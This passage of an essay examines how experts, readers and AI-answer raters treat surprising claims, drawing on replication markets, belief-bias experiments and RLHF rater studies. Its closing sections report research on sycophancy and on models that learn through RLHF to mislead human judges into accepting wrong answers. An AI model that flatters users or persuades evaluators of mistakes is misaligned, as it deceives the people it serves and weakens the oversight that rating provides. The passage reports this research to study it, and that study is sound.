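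On these figures, when specialists doubt a published social science finding, it replicates between a tenth and a third of the time. That is far above the 1% prior in the cancer drug example because these findings already had a study supporting them. Dreber and colleagues estimated what the traders would have thought before that study by working backwards from the market price, using the size and significance level of each study. The median prior was 8.8%, and it rose to 56% after the original positive result. A successful replication raised it to 98%, and a failed one lowered it to 6.3%.

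Going from 8.8% to 56% takes a likelihood ratio of about 13. A prior of 8.8% means odds of a little over 10 to 1 against, so one positive study is just enough to make a typical hypothesis in these journals more likely true than not. These priors may be too low, however, because the calculation assumes the significance levels are accurate. If researchers tried several analyses and reported the one that gave a positive result, that result was weaker evidence than it looked, and the traders must have started from a higher prior to end up at the same price.

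The same market offers a rough test for the extra penalty, beyond the discount that the odds justify. If traders had counted their doubts twice, doubtful findings would have replicated more often than their prices implied. The line that Dreber and colleagues fitted to prices and outcomes had a slope of 0.995, so the replication rate rose almost exactly in step with the price, but the whole line sat about 17 points below where accurate prices would have put it. On that line, a finding priced at 30 cents had about a 13% chance of replicating. With only 41 studies, the 17 points could be chance. Still, there is no sign here that specialists with money at stake were too hard on findings they doubted, and some sign that they were too optimistic about findings in general.

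That result may not hold for a rater with five minutes or a referee with a theory to defend. The traders had two weeks, a financial reason to be right, and other people's prices to learn from. They were also predicting whether a finding would replicate, which is not quite the same as judging whether a claim is true. The Open Science Collaboration points out that an alternative explanation for a finding may also explain its replication. If a whole field misreads what a questionnaire measures, the replication can match the original study, and forecasters who share the misreading will be scored as correct. Some of the failed replications probably missed a real effect, so a true claim can also be counted as false. Samples like these also leave out discoveries that a whole field refused to publish or believe.

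### Language models as forecasters

Language models can make the same kind of forecast. For *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo and colleagues (2024) took abstracts from a neuroscience journal and made a second version of each, changing the result, for example by reversing the direction of an effect, but keeping the background and methods. They then asked 171 neuroscientists and several language models to pick the real abstract. The neuroscientists were right 63.4% of the time on average, and the models 81.4%.

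Luo and colleagues did not ask the models to choose between the versions. They calculated how predictable each version was, word by word, and counted the more predictable one as the model's choice. This tests only typicality, meaning how probable a text is under a language model trained on ordinary text. The test works very well, which is a point in favour of plausibility checking. Most results in neuroscience evidently follow the patterns of earlier ones closely enough for a model to detect those patterns.

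In the other 18.6% of cases, the real finding read as less likely than an invented one, so a rule that always picks the more predictable version gets every one of them wrong. More confidence or repetition would not help, because the rule is based only on predictability. Adding more models would not help much either. The models largely agreed with each other on which abstracts were hard (an average correlation of 0.75) but hardly agreed with the neuroscientists (0.15). A panel of models is therefore close to a panel with one prior, while a model and a neuroscientist together might catch mistakes that either would make alone.

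The task was also easier than real grading in one respect. One of the two versions was always true, so the model only had to pick the likelier one. An evaluator grading a single answer has to decide how unlikely it must seem before they reject it.

Forecasting gets harder in fields that change quickly. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people and models could pick which of two ideas for improving AI systems had done better in tests. On ideas about language processing, human experts were right 48.9% of the time, which is no better than guessing. A version of GPT-4.1 trained for the task and able to look up earlier papers was right 64.4% of the time on the same questions and 77% on the full set. The best general models of the day, without that training, also did no better than guessing, but they are now well over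 a year old and newer ones may do better.

Psychologists could tell a good finding from a bad one about 70% of the time, but AI researchers could not tell which of two ideas would work. This difference matters more than the exact scores, because it shows that plausibility checks are less reliable in fields with weaker regularities. An expert in such a field can still feel just as sure of a judgement.

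### Promising ideas that disappointed

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) found experts making the opposite mistake to false rejection. An earlier study had found that expert reviewers rated research ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from human researchers. Si and his colleagues recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas of both kinds, assigned at random. Each spent more than 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper, which other researchers reviewed without knowing where the idea had come from.

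Scores fell further for the language model's ideas than for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, excitement and effectiveness. The model's ideas lost the lead they had held on paper, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures.

So the reviewers' first impressions poorly predicted what would happen when somebody did the experiment. If anything, the reviewers had overrated ideas that looked fresh, much as the traders overrated published findings, so this doesn't show that reviewers undervalue surprising ideas. However, the second set of scores also came from reviewers, who had results to look at by then but could still have marked down a paper whose results they found hard to believe.

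### Counterexamples in mathematics

In mathematics, a proof settles whether a statement is true, so failed replications don't complicate the question of how often the expected answer was right. A conjecture is usually a statement that somebody believed for good reasons but couldn't prove. A single case in which the statement fails, called a counterexample, shows that the belief was wrong.

The large number of recent AI results has made this easier to count. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and examined how the solved ones were resolved. Among the 300 most mentioned, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results and about a quarter of the results people had produced over the previous decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports counterexamples for 78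 (21%) of the 372 problems on which OpenAI released results in October 2026.

Taken at face value, these figures would mean that the conjectured answer is wrong in about one case in four or five. A mathematician who hears that someone has disproved a well-known conjecture would then start from odds of about 3 or 4 to 1 against, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5 would make the news more likely true than not. The cancer drug and the typical psychology hypothesis needed much stronger evidence.

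There are two reasons not to take these figures quite at face value. First, solved problems are not a random sample. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems and made progress on 372, and if false conjectures are easier to refute than true ones are to prove, counterexamples will be over-represented among the successes. Second, the share of counterexamples is not the share of refuted conjectures, because Leech and colleagues class the remaining results as general proofs, which can also disprove a statement.

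Disproofs aren't always surprising, either. Mathematicians had once hoped that the Mertens conjecture, a statement about sums over the whole numbers, was true, because it would have implied the Riemann hypothesis. But most specialists already expected it to be false by the time Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985. Their proof showed that a counterexample must exist but didn't identify one.

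A proof can be more surprising than the statement it proves. One of the October results shows that the zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Anyone who believed the Riemann hypothesis already believed this, since the hypothesis says that all the relevant zeros have real part exactly 1/2. Yet Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Calegari describing it as a result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH". A referee could have found the statement entirely plausible but still found it very hard to believe that anyone had proved it. Greiffenhagen's editors described that kind of suspicion, which would have been misleading here.

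## How people doubt claims that contradict them

The editors in Greiffenhagen's study became suspicious of some results before anyone found a mistake in them. People judge everyday claims similarly. They form a quick impression of whether a claim fits what they believe, decide how closely to examine it, and then reach a verdict. At each stage, people can become less likely to accept a correct claim because it surprises them.

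### A first impression of fit

A person's first impression of a claim depends partly on how easily they take it in, which psychologists call processing fluency. Familiar things are easier to take in. In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed that seeing nonsense words and unfamiliar symbols more often makes people like them more, even though they gain nothing from them. This is called the mere exposure effect.

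Repetition also makes statements more believable. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino gave college students 60 plausible trivia statements on each of three occasions, two weeks apart. The students rated from 1 to 7 how sure they were that each statement was true. Twenty of the statements appeared every time, and their average rating rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7. The rise occurred for both true and false statements. Ratings of the other statements stayed level.

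People are more likely to believe a statement when it is repeated. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, and usually explain it as people taking ease of reading as a sign of truth. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz tested this explanation without repeating any statements. People judged statements true slightly more often when the colour of the print stood out from the background. Knowing the right answer only partly protects people from the effect. Lisa Fazio and colleagues found in 2015 that repetition raised belief even in statements that contradicted what participants knew, such as the claim that a sari is a Scottish skirt.

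Relying on fluency can be reasonable if most of the statements that people hear often are true. But it puts new claims at a disadvantage, whether or not they are correct. The disadvantage seems small, at about half a point out of seven, and may be smaller still when people can picture what a claim describes, as they could in Connell and Keane's experiments.

The other part of the first impression is whether the claim agrees with what the listener believes. In their 2010 paper *Epistemic Vigilance*, the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and six colleagues argued that this check is a normal filter on testimony. People depend on what others tell them, but they would do badly if they believed everything, because others can be mistaken or dishonest. Checking for conflicts takes little extra effort, because understanding a sentence already brings related beliefs to mind. The check can miss conflicts,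 though. For example, people briefly shown a playing card in the wrong colour often see a normal card.

According to Sperber and colleagues, how a listener responds to a claim that contradicts their belief depends on how much they trust the source and how firmly they hold the belief. A listener who doubts the source can reject the claim. One who trusts the source and holds the belief loosely can change the belief. If both the source and the belief seem solid, the listener has to reduce their trust in the source or change the belief. This way of filtering claims is compatible with Bayes' rule, but it may still be too strict, even if it is useful in general.

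Sperber and colleagues also described how a speaker can convince a listener of a surprising claim that the listener might otherwise reject. The speaker gives an argument, so the listener can judge the reasons instead of taking the speaker's word. This works only if the listener examines the reasons fairly and recognises a good argument even when its conclusion seems wrong.

### How hard to look

*Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reports the best-known experiment on how people examine unwelcome evidence. The participants were 48 Stanford students, half firmly in favour of the death penalty and half firmly against it. Each student read about two studies that the experimenters had invented, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it doesn't. One study compared murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring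 states. The experimenters varied which method went with which result, so a real difference between the methods could not explain which study the students preferred.

The students rated how well each study had been done, from −8 to 8. On average, supporters of the death penalty gave 1.5 to the study that found deterrence and −1.6 to the one that didn't, while opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3 (reprinted in Guess and Coppock, 2020). Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure online with 118 people and found gaps of about the same size, so the finding that people rate studies more highly when they agree with the results is solid.

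It is reasonable to lose some trust in a source that reports improbable results, so that finding alone doesn't show that people judged the studies unfairly. What the students did in between matters more, and Edwards and Smith (1996) examined it directly in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*.

Edwards and Smith recorded students' opinions on seven issues, including the death penalty and parental consent for abortion. Four to six weeks later, the students read a one-sentence argument for each side of each issue. The researchers told them to judge only how well the conclusion followed from the reason given, and reminded them that this was different from agreeing with the conclusion. On five of the seven issues, the students rated arguments they disagreed with about half as strong as arguments they agreed with. They also spent longer reading the arguments they disagreed with.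 When asked to list their thoughts, they wrote more about conclusions they rejected, and most of those thoughts were objections.

People examine an unwelcome argument more closely and look for faults in it, rather than simply ignoring it. In their second experiment, which used a single argument against the death penalty, students who disagreed with it listed 5.2 thoughts on average, compared with 3.5 for those who agreed. *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) found the same pattern with affirmative action and gun control. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) pooled 51 experiments with over 18,000 participants and found that liberals and conservatives were about equally biased. Experts do this too. The scientists in Koehler's study rated studies more highly when the results matched their beliefs, and referees in an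 experiment by Michael Mahoney more often noticed an error in a paper when they disliked its results.

Edwards and Smith point out that looking harder at unwelcome arguments can be rational. Searching for mistakes takes effort, so it makes sense to search where they are more likely, as in arguments for improbable conclusions. A scientist whose experiment fails to show a well-established effect is right to check the equipment first.

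People who look harder for faults in an argument they disagree with can wrongly conclude that it is worse than one they agree with. Suppose two arguments are equally good and each has four weaknesses. A quick reading reveals one weakness and a determined search reveals three. A reader who searches only the unwelcome argument will find three weaknesses in it and one in the other, and will think it worse unless they allow for how much harder they looked. If the reader also marks the conclusion down for being improbable, they count their prior belief twice, because it already led them to find the extra faults.

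People do seem to fail to make this allowance. Edwards and Smith noticed that students sometimes listed the same objection more than once in different words, and pointed out that the repeats weren't additional objections. One student, answering the claim that gay couples should not adopt, wrote that they could provide as much care as heterosexual couples, and then that they could provide as much monitoring and financial support. In the second experiment, this repetition was most common among students who both disagreed with the argument and felt strongly about the issue.

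Ditto and Lopez (1992) found a similar difference in how long people take to accept good and bad news. Participants put saliva on a strip of paper that supposedly tested for an enzyme deficiency. The researchers told some that the strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others that it would turn green if they didn't (Decision Science News, *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*). The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, so the second group got the bad result. Edwards and Smith report that the second group waited about 30 seconds longer before deciding that the test had finished. These participants also rated the test as less accurate and thought of more ways to explain the result away.

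Some of that extra waiting could be justified. Participants believed that the strip might take anywhere from 10 seconds to two minutes to change. Suppose someone thinks they have a 5% chance of being deficient, and that a strip that is going to change is equally likely to do so at any moment in that period. If green means healthy, they should wait about 114 seconds before concluding from an unchanged strip that they are probably deficient. If green means deficient, they are already 95% sure they are healthy when they start. A person with no preference about the result might therefore wait longer before accepting the bad one. Wanting to be healthy could also make people wait longer, and waiting time alone can't separate that motive from the effect of their prior beliefs.

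People also accept results they agree with too quickly. Bishop (2019), in *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, gives the example of treating toddlers who are late to talk. Only a minority of those treated at 18 months still have language problems at two, but about as many untreated toddlers improve, so the improvement doesn't show that the treatment works. Practitioners who expect it to work have little reason to ask for that comparison.

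### Whether the same evidence drives people apart

Lord and colleagues' second and more famous claim was that both sides became more extreme after reading both studies. Supporters of the death penalty said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of it, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it. If balanced evidence has this effect, at least one side seems to be misusing the evidence.

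This claim has held up much less well than the claim about ratings. The students reported how much they thought their opinions had changed, which isn't the same as measuring the opinions before and after. Guess and Coppock also found polarization in such reports, but note that no replication measuring opinions directly had found it. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found polarization in reported change on capital punishment. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that people do actually shift from a moderate to a more extreme position, but infrequently.

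Lord and colleagues also had no comparison group, since everyone read the same mixture of evidence. Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to read different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence. People on both sides shifted their views in the direction of the evidence they received. So people can call a contrary study badly done and still learn from it.

Participants who move in the right direction may still be double counting, because an evaluator who double counts also moves that way, but not far enough. These experiments didn't establish how far participants should have moved, so they couldn't detect an extra penalty.

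Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp showed in 2014 that even real polarization need not be irrational. If two people disagree only about whether a claim is true, and agree about how probable the evidence would be in either case, the same evidence must shift their beliefs in the same direction. But if they also disagree about something else that affects what the evidence means, it can rationally shift their beliefs in opposite directions.

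Suppose an industry institute announces that a food additive is safe. An honest institute would have an 80% chance of announcing this if the additive were safe and a 20% chance if it weren't. For a dishonest institute that issues reassurances to cover up trouble, the chances would be 20% if the additive were safe and 80% if it weren't. One person is 60% sure that the additive is safe and 90% sure that the institute is honest. Another is 40% sure that the additive is safe and only 10% sure that the institute is honest. By Bayes' rule, the announcement should raise the first person's confidence that the additive is safe to 81% and lower the second person's to 19%.

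Jern and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to earlier experiments and argued that some of the polarization in them could be rational. Whether it was rational depends on what the participants believed about the researchers and their methods, which the experimenters mostly hadn't asked. The two people in the example still disagree more than before, so at least one is now further from the truth. Better reasoning about this announcement wouldn't help that person, because the problem is a bad prior about the institute.

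### Rejecting valid arguments

Logic puzzles avoid most of these difficulties, because whether a conclusion follows from its premises doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs about the world. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave students arguments such as this one:

- No addictive things are inexpensive.
- Some cigarettes are inexpensive.
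- Therefore, some cigarettes are not addictive.

The argument is valid, so the conclusion must be true if the premises are. But few people believe the conclusion. Evans and colleagues made a believable version by swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things", which gives the conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes. They also made invalid versions of both. They told the students to assume the information was true and to say only whether the conclusion followed. The table gives the percentage of students who said it did.

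| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (24 students) | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| Second (64 students) | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| Third (32 students) | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

Over the three experiments, students rejected about 44% of the valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions and 11% of those with believable ones. Someone who disbelieves the conclusion about cigarettes can reasonably deny the premise that nothing addictive is cheap, which is false. Many students instead denied that the conclusion followed from the premises. When people respond this way to a surprising claim backed by a sound argument, they wrongly reject the argument itself.

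False acceptances were even more common. Students accepted most of the invalid arguments that had believable conclusions, and in the first experiment they accepted them as often as the valid ones. But disbelief also made people more likely to reject a conclusion, in addition to belief making them more likely to accept one. *Necessity, possibility and belief* found that people were much more willing to reject unbelievable conclusions than neutral or abstract ones.

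The students' comments on their answers suggest that the penalty depends on which parts of the argument they attended to. In the second experiment, of the 25 students who mentioned both premises when discussing a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion, 24 accepted it, compared with only 5 of the 23 who didn't mention both. The difference was smaller in the third experiment, at about 67% against 39%. Some students may have made up their minds first and found reasons afterwards, so the figures don't prove that attending to the premises keeps people from rejecting a valid argument.

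Evans and colleagues considered two main explanations for belief bias. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues call them selective scrutiny and misinterpreted necessity in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. Under selective scrutiny, people accept a believable conclusion without much thought and check the logic only when they disbelieve it. Under misinterpreted necessity, people don't fully grasp that a conclusion has to follow from the premises, so they rely on belief when the premises allow the conclusion but don't prove it. Stressing this requirement doesn't reliably help. The bias persisted when Evans and colleagues stressed it in their third experiment, and it persisted under fuller instructions in one experiment in *Debiasing by instruction*.

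### A higher bar or worse reasoning

Both explanations were meant to account for why, in the table, validity affected the students' answers more when the conclusion was unbelievable. In the third experiment, the students accepted valid arguments 47 percentage points more often than invalid ones if the conclusion was unbelievable, but only 24 points more often if it was believable. Psychologists took this to mean that people reason better about conclusions they disbelieve.

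Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit challenged that reading in 2010 using signal detection theory, which assumes that each argument feels more or less strong to the person judging it, and that the person says "valid" if the feeling exceeds some threshold. Valid arguments feel stronger on average, but some invalid ones feel stronger than some valid ones. The distance between the averages measures how well the person can tell valid from invalid, while the threshold measures only how willing they are to say "valid".

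Suppose valid arguments feel one unit stronger than invalid ones on average, and each kind varies around its average with a standard deviation of one unit. If a person's threshold for accepting an argument is half a unit below the invalid average, they accept 93% of valid arguments and 69% of invalid ones. If the threshold rises to one unit above the invalid average, they accept 50% and 16%. The gap between the two acceptance rates grows from 24 points to 34, although the person's ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones hasn't changed. Dube and colleagues concluded from their experiments that belief moves the threshold without changing this ability.

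The students in Evans's third experiment don't quite fit this simple model. Under its assumptions, they separated valid from invalid arguments by about 1.6 units when the conclusions were unbelievable and 0.9 when they were believable. But the experiment had only 32 students. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, combined 22 studies with 993 participants and found that believability generally didn't affect how well people told valid arguments from invalid ones.

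Alternatively, a believable conclusion might make an argument feel stronger, whether or not it is valid, without changing the threshold for accepting it. This would produce almost the same answers as a change in threshold. To separate the two explanations, Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017), in *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, gave one group only believable conclusions and another only unbelievable ones. If belief changed how strong the arguments felt, each group should have adjusted its threshold to suit the arguments it saw, and the groups should have accepted about the same number. The group with believable conclusions still accepted more, which favours a change in threshold.

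The threshold account makes belief bias look much like the discount in Bayes' rule, where a less probable claim also needs stronger evidence. In the invented example, the lower threshold would be best if 73% of arguments with believable conclusions were valid, and the higher one would be best if only 38% of those with unbelievable conclusions were. Proportions like these may be roughly right outside the laboratory. But in Evans's experiments, half of the arguments of each kind were valid, so the odds didn't justify the higher threshold. The students may have applied a habit that is sensible outside the laboratory to a task where it wasn't.

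Belief does seem to affect people's ability to judge arguments under some conditions. In *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, beliefs made no difference when people saw two arguments side by side and had to pick the valid one. When they could view only one set of premises at a time, they judged unbelievable conclusions more accurately than believable ones. *The neural correlates of belief bias* cites a 2013 study by Trippas and colleagues in which believability affected accuracy as well as the threshold for accepting an argument among people of higher cognitive ability, on complex arguments, and when there was no time limit. Extra scrutiny may improve judgments under those conditions, but they don't all hold for a rater who has five minutes for each answer.

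## What human raters reward in AI answers

Evans's students knew to judge only the logic, but their beliefs still affected their answers. Raters who compare chatbot answers usually get a looser instruction, such as to pick the more helpful one, which leaves more room for their beliefs. Researchers have mostly studied which features raters favour, and seldom how often raters reject a correct answer.

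### Agreement with the user

Language models tend to tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) asked whether raters' preferences contribute to it. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset made by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A rater had already chosen the more helpful answer in each pair. GPT-4 then compared the two answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, humor, and agreement with the user's beliefs.

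Sharma and colleagues used these comparisons to predict the raters' choices, with the same curve that turns reward model scores into probabilities:

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …))

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if answer B has more, and 0 if they have the same amount. Each α is that feature's weight. The fitted formula predicted 71.3% of choices that were not used to fit it, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

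Agreement with the user's beliefs was the strongest feature in the main analysis, but no feature had a large effect. An answer that did better than the other on one feature and tied on the rest won at most about 56% of the time. Truthfulness also helped. When Sharma and colleagues left out part of the data or one of the features, agreement stayed near the top, though an authoritative tone sometimes came first. Agreement also had an advantage in the ranking because its figure combines two labels, for beliefs the user stated and beliefs the user implied.

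This is evidence about plausibility checks only if the rater shared the user's beliefs. In this dataset, the user and the rater were the same person. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) explain in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a worker typed a message, read two answers, chose one and continued the conversation. So an answer that contradicted the user usually contradicted the rater's own beliefs, although a worker could have pretended to hold an opinion to get a conversation going.

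Bai and colleagues told their workers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check many facts. Workers often preferred answers with broken web addresses, even though they could have found the problem with one click. The data may also reflect the habits of a few people, since at one stage about 20 workers had produced around 80% of it.

Agreeing with a user is a fault only if the user is wrong. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore used a language model to label whether each user's claim was valid, in the same dataset and two others. They also scored how far each answer agreed with the claim. The table shows how often raters preferred the answer that agreed more with the claim.

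| Dataset | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dataset | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference was for agreement with correct claims. When users in Anthropic's dataset made valid factual claims, the more agreeable answer won 14.5 percentage points more often than it lost.

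Cases in which the user was wrong are more telling, because a correct answer then has to contradict the rater. On invalid claims about morals or relationships, the more agreeable answer's lead shrank to 3.4 points in Anthropic's dataset, and in Community Alignment it trailed by 2.3 points. In Chatbot Arena, it led by 23.4 points. Chatbot Arena is a public website where people vote on answers to their own questions, so the rater is the user. These users tended to reject answers that challenged them, at least on personal matters, where the correct answer is hardest to determine. The preference for agreement was also stronger when users showed little openness to being contradicted.

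It can be reasonable to trust a source more when it confirms what you already believe, as Gentzkow and Shapiro's newspaper readers did. People seem to treat chatbots the same way. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

### Corrections of popular misconceptions

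Sharma and colleagues ran a second test in which they knew which answer was right. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. It looks white from there, and only looks yellow from the ground because the air scatters blue light more than other colours. In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. One answer agreed and argued convincingly for the misconception, another disagreed without giving a reason, and a third corrected the user and explained why.

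They sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty by asking Claude 2 how likely each one was to be true. The easiest level includes the claim that climate change is a hoax, and the second hardest includes the claim that there is no gravity on the International Space Station. The levels therefore measure how surprising the correct answer would be to Claude 2, not to the raters.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored answers that agreed with a user's misconception higher than answers that disagreed without explanation 95% of the time. That isn't very damning, since an answer like "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me" gives the user almost no information. When the correction came with an explanation, the reward model usually scored it higher than the agreeing answer. But on the hardest misconceptions, the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

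Five crowdworkers without internet access also compared each correction that included an explanation with the answer that agreed with the misconception. They usually preferred the correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder. Sharma and colleagues plotted how often the workers preferred the agreeing answer, on a scale marked up to 40%, but did not print the exact figures.

A rater who chooses a wrong answer over a right one both accepts a false answer and rejects a correct one, so this experiment measures how often people reject correct answers. The results suggest that they do so more often when the truth is less obvious, but don't show why. The agreeing answer was the one a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts, so raters were comparing the correction with an unusually persuasive wrong answer. The crowdworkers were also not the users who had stated the misconceptions,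 and nobody recorded what the crowdworkers believed beforehand.

Even a crowdworker who believed the misconception might have judged reasonably. Someone who is 80% sure that the sun looks yellow from space, and who finds both explanations equally convincing, should choose the wrong one. To show that raters penalized correct answers more than their beliefs justified, Sharma and colleagues would have needed to know how sure each rater was and how much the explanation should have changed that.

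### Familiar text

Raters may also mark an answer down because it reads unlike the text they are used to. Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters prefer typical text, partly because of fluency effects known from psychology. They tested this on HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people scored each answer for correctness and, separately, for overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers, each pair responding to the same question and having equal correctness scores, and checked whether the more typical answer scored higher for helpfulness.

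They modelled the reward r that an answer y to a question x receives as

r(x, y) = u(x, y) + α log p(y | x) + ε(x)

Here u is how useful the answer really is, and p is the probability that a base model gives it. A base model is a language model trained only to predict ordinary text, without any ratings. The last term is noise that affects all answers to a question equally. If α is above zero, raters give extra credit to more typical answers.

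Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer that was one standard deviation more typical than its rival won about 59% of the time. The estimates were lower, at 0.46 and 0.49, when they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness.

Training can make this preference stronger. In RLHF, developers look for the answer probabilities π that maximise

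E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ p)

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the base model, where KL is a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities and β sets how much the difference matters. For a single question, the whole expression equals

−β E[log(π / (p e^(r/β)))]

It is largest when π is proportional to p e^(r/β). Putting in the formula for r turns e^(r/β) into e^(u/β) × p^(α/β), times a noise factor that is the same for every answer and so cancels out. The result is

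π(y | x) ∝ p(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × e^(u(x, y)/β)

The raters' preference for typical text raises the exponent on p, which would otherwise be 1, so answers that were already common become more common.

Suppose two answers are equally useful, and the base model gives the first four times as often as the second. If α is 0.57 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 6.7, and the trained model gives the first answer 4^6.7, or about 10,800, times as often. For the trained model to give both equally often, the second answer's usefulness would have to be 0.93 higher than the first's, compared with 0.14 higher if raters didn't care about typicality. Zhang and colleagues describe a model that was asked five times for a joke about coffee and made the same pun about getting "mugged" every time.

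But that calculation greatly exaggerates the effect, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If both answers are 100 tokens long, the right weight is 0.0057, not 0.57. The exponent is then 1.057, and the first answer becomes only 4.3 times as common as the second. The second answer would need a lead of 0.15 to become equally common. So the derivation shows the direction in which training shifts a model, but these estimates don't show that the shift is large.

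The study is also weak on false rejection, because people supplied the correctness scores. If a rater wrongly gave a surprising correct answer a low score, Zhang and colleagues would have matched it with answers that deserved their low scores. Their method detects a preference for familiar text beyond the raters' judgement of correctness, but misses any bias within that judgement.

Typical text also differs from believable claims. "Reno is west of San Diego" surprises people but uses ordinary words, while a familiar fact in strange wording may be very improbable as text. Typical answers may also have deserved some of the credit raters gave them, since familiar wording can make one of two equally correct answers easier to follow.

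### Confident wording

Tone has a clearer effect on whether raters notice mistakes. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), language models summarised news articles, described products and explained how to do things. The researchers used hidden instructions to make the models sound cautious and unsure in some answers and authoritative in others. Crowdworkers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google and mark any errors. The researchers also checked 300 of the answers carefully themselves. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused to help.

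| Style of answer | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Hosking and colleagues found one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Even if every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they caught at most about a fifth of the errors in ordinary answers and a tenth of those in assertive ones. This is strong evidence that they accepted false claims. It also suggests that raters don't always look things up when told to.

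Crowdworkers may have rejected some correct answers that were written cautiously. They marked more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although Hosking and colleagues found fewer. Out of 1,000 cautious answers, 125 would contain a real error, and crowdworkers would mark 71 as containing one. If they spotted real errors no better than in ordinary answers, they would catch at most 26 of the 125, and the other 45 or so answers they marked would be correct. But caution may have made real errors easier to spot, so all 71 marks could be right. Hosking and colleagues also checked only 50 or 60 answers in each style, so part of the difference could be chance.

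If raters do distrust cautious wording, they would probably mark down surprising correct answers more than others, because a model has good reason to express doubt about an unlikely answer.

Another result comes closer to showing raters rejecting true statements. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different question from the one on the screen. The swap made the answer irrelevant but its statements no less true, and the researchers had told crowdworkers to judge facts regardless of the question. Crowdworkers still marked these answers as factually wrong more often. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a general impression first and let it affect their other judgements. Alternatively, the mismatch may have made raters look harder and find real errors, as Edwards and Smith's students did with arguments they disagreed with.

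Factual errors had little effect on overall ratings, which a separate group gave on a scale of 1 to 5 by whatever standards they liked. Refusing to answer lowered the ratings most, and by much more than factual errors did. In the experiment on tone, assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, though better answers may simply sound more assertive.

### Models that learn to persuade raters

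If raters accept confident mistakes, a model trained on their ratings could learn to make its mistakes more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this by having people judge answers from a model before and after RLHF. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long story was right, after reading the model's argument for one of them. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests. For the story questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena.

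| Task | Overall error rate, before and after RLHF | False acceptance rate, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, specific reward model | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

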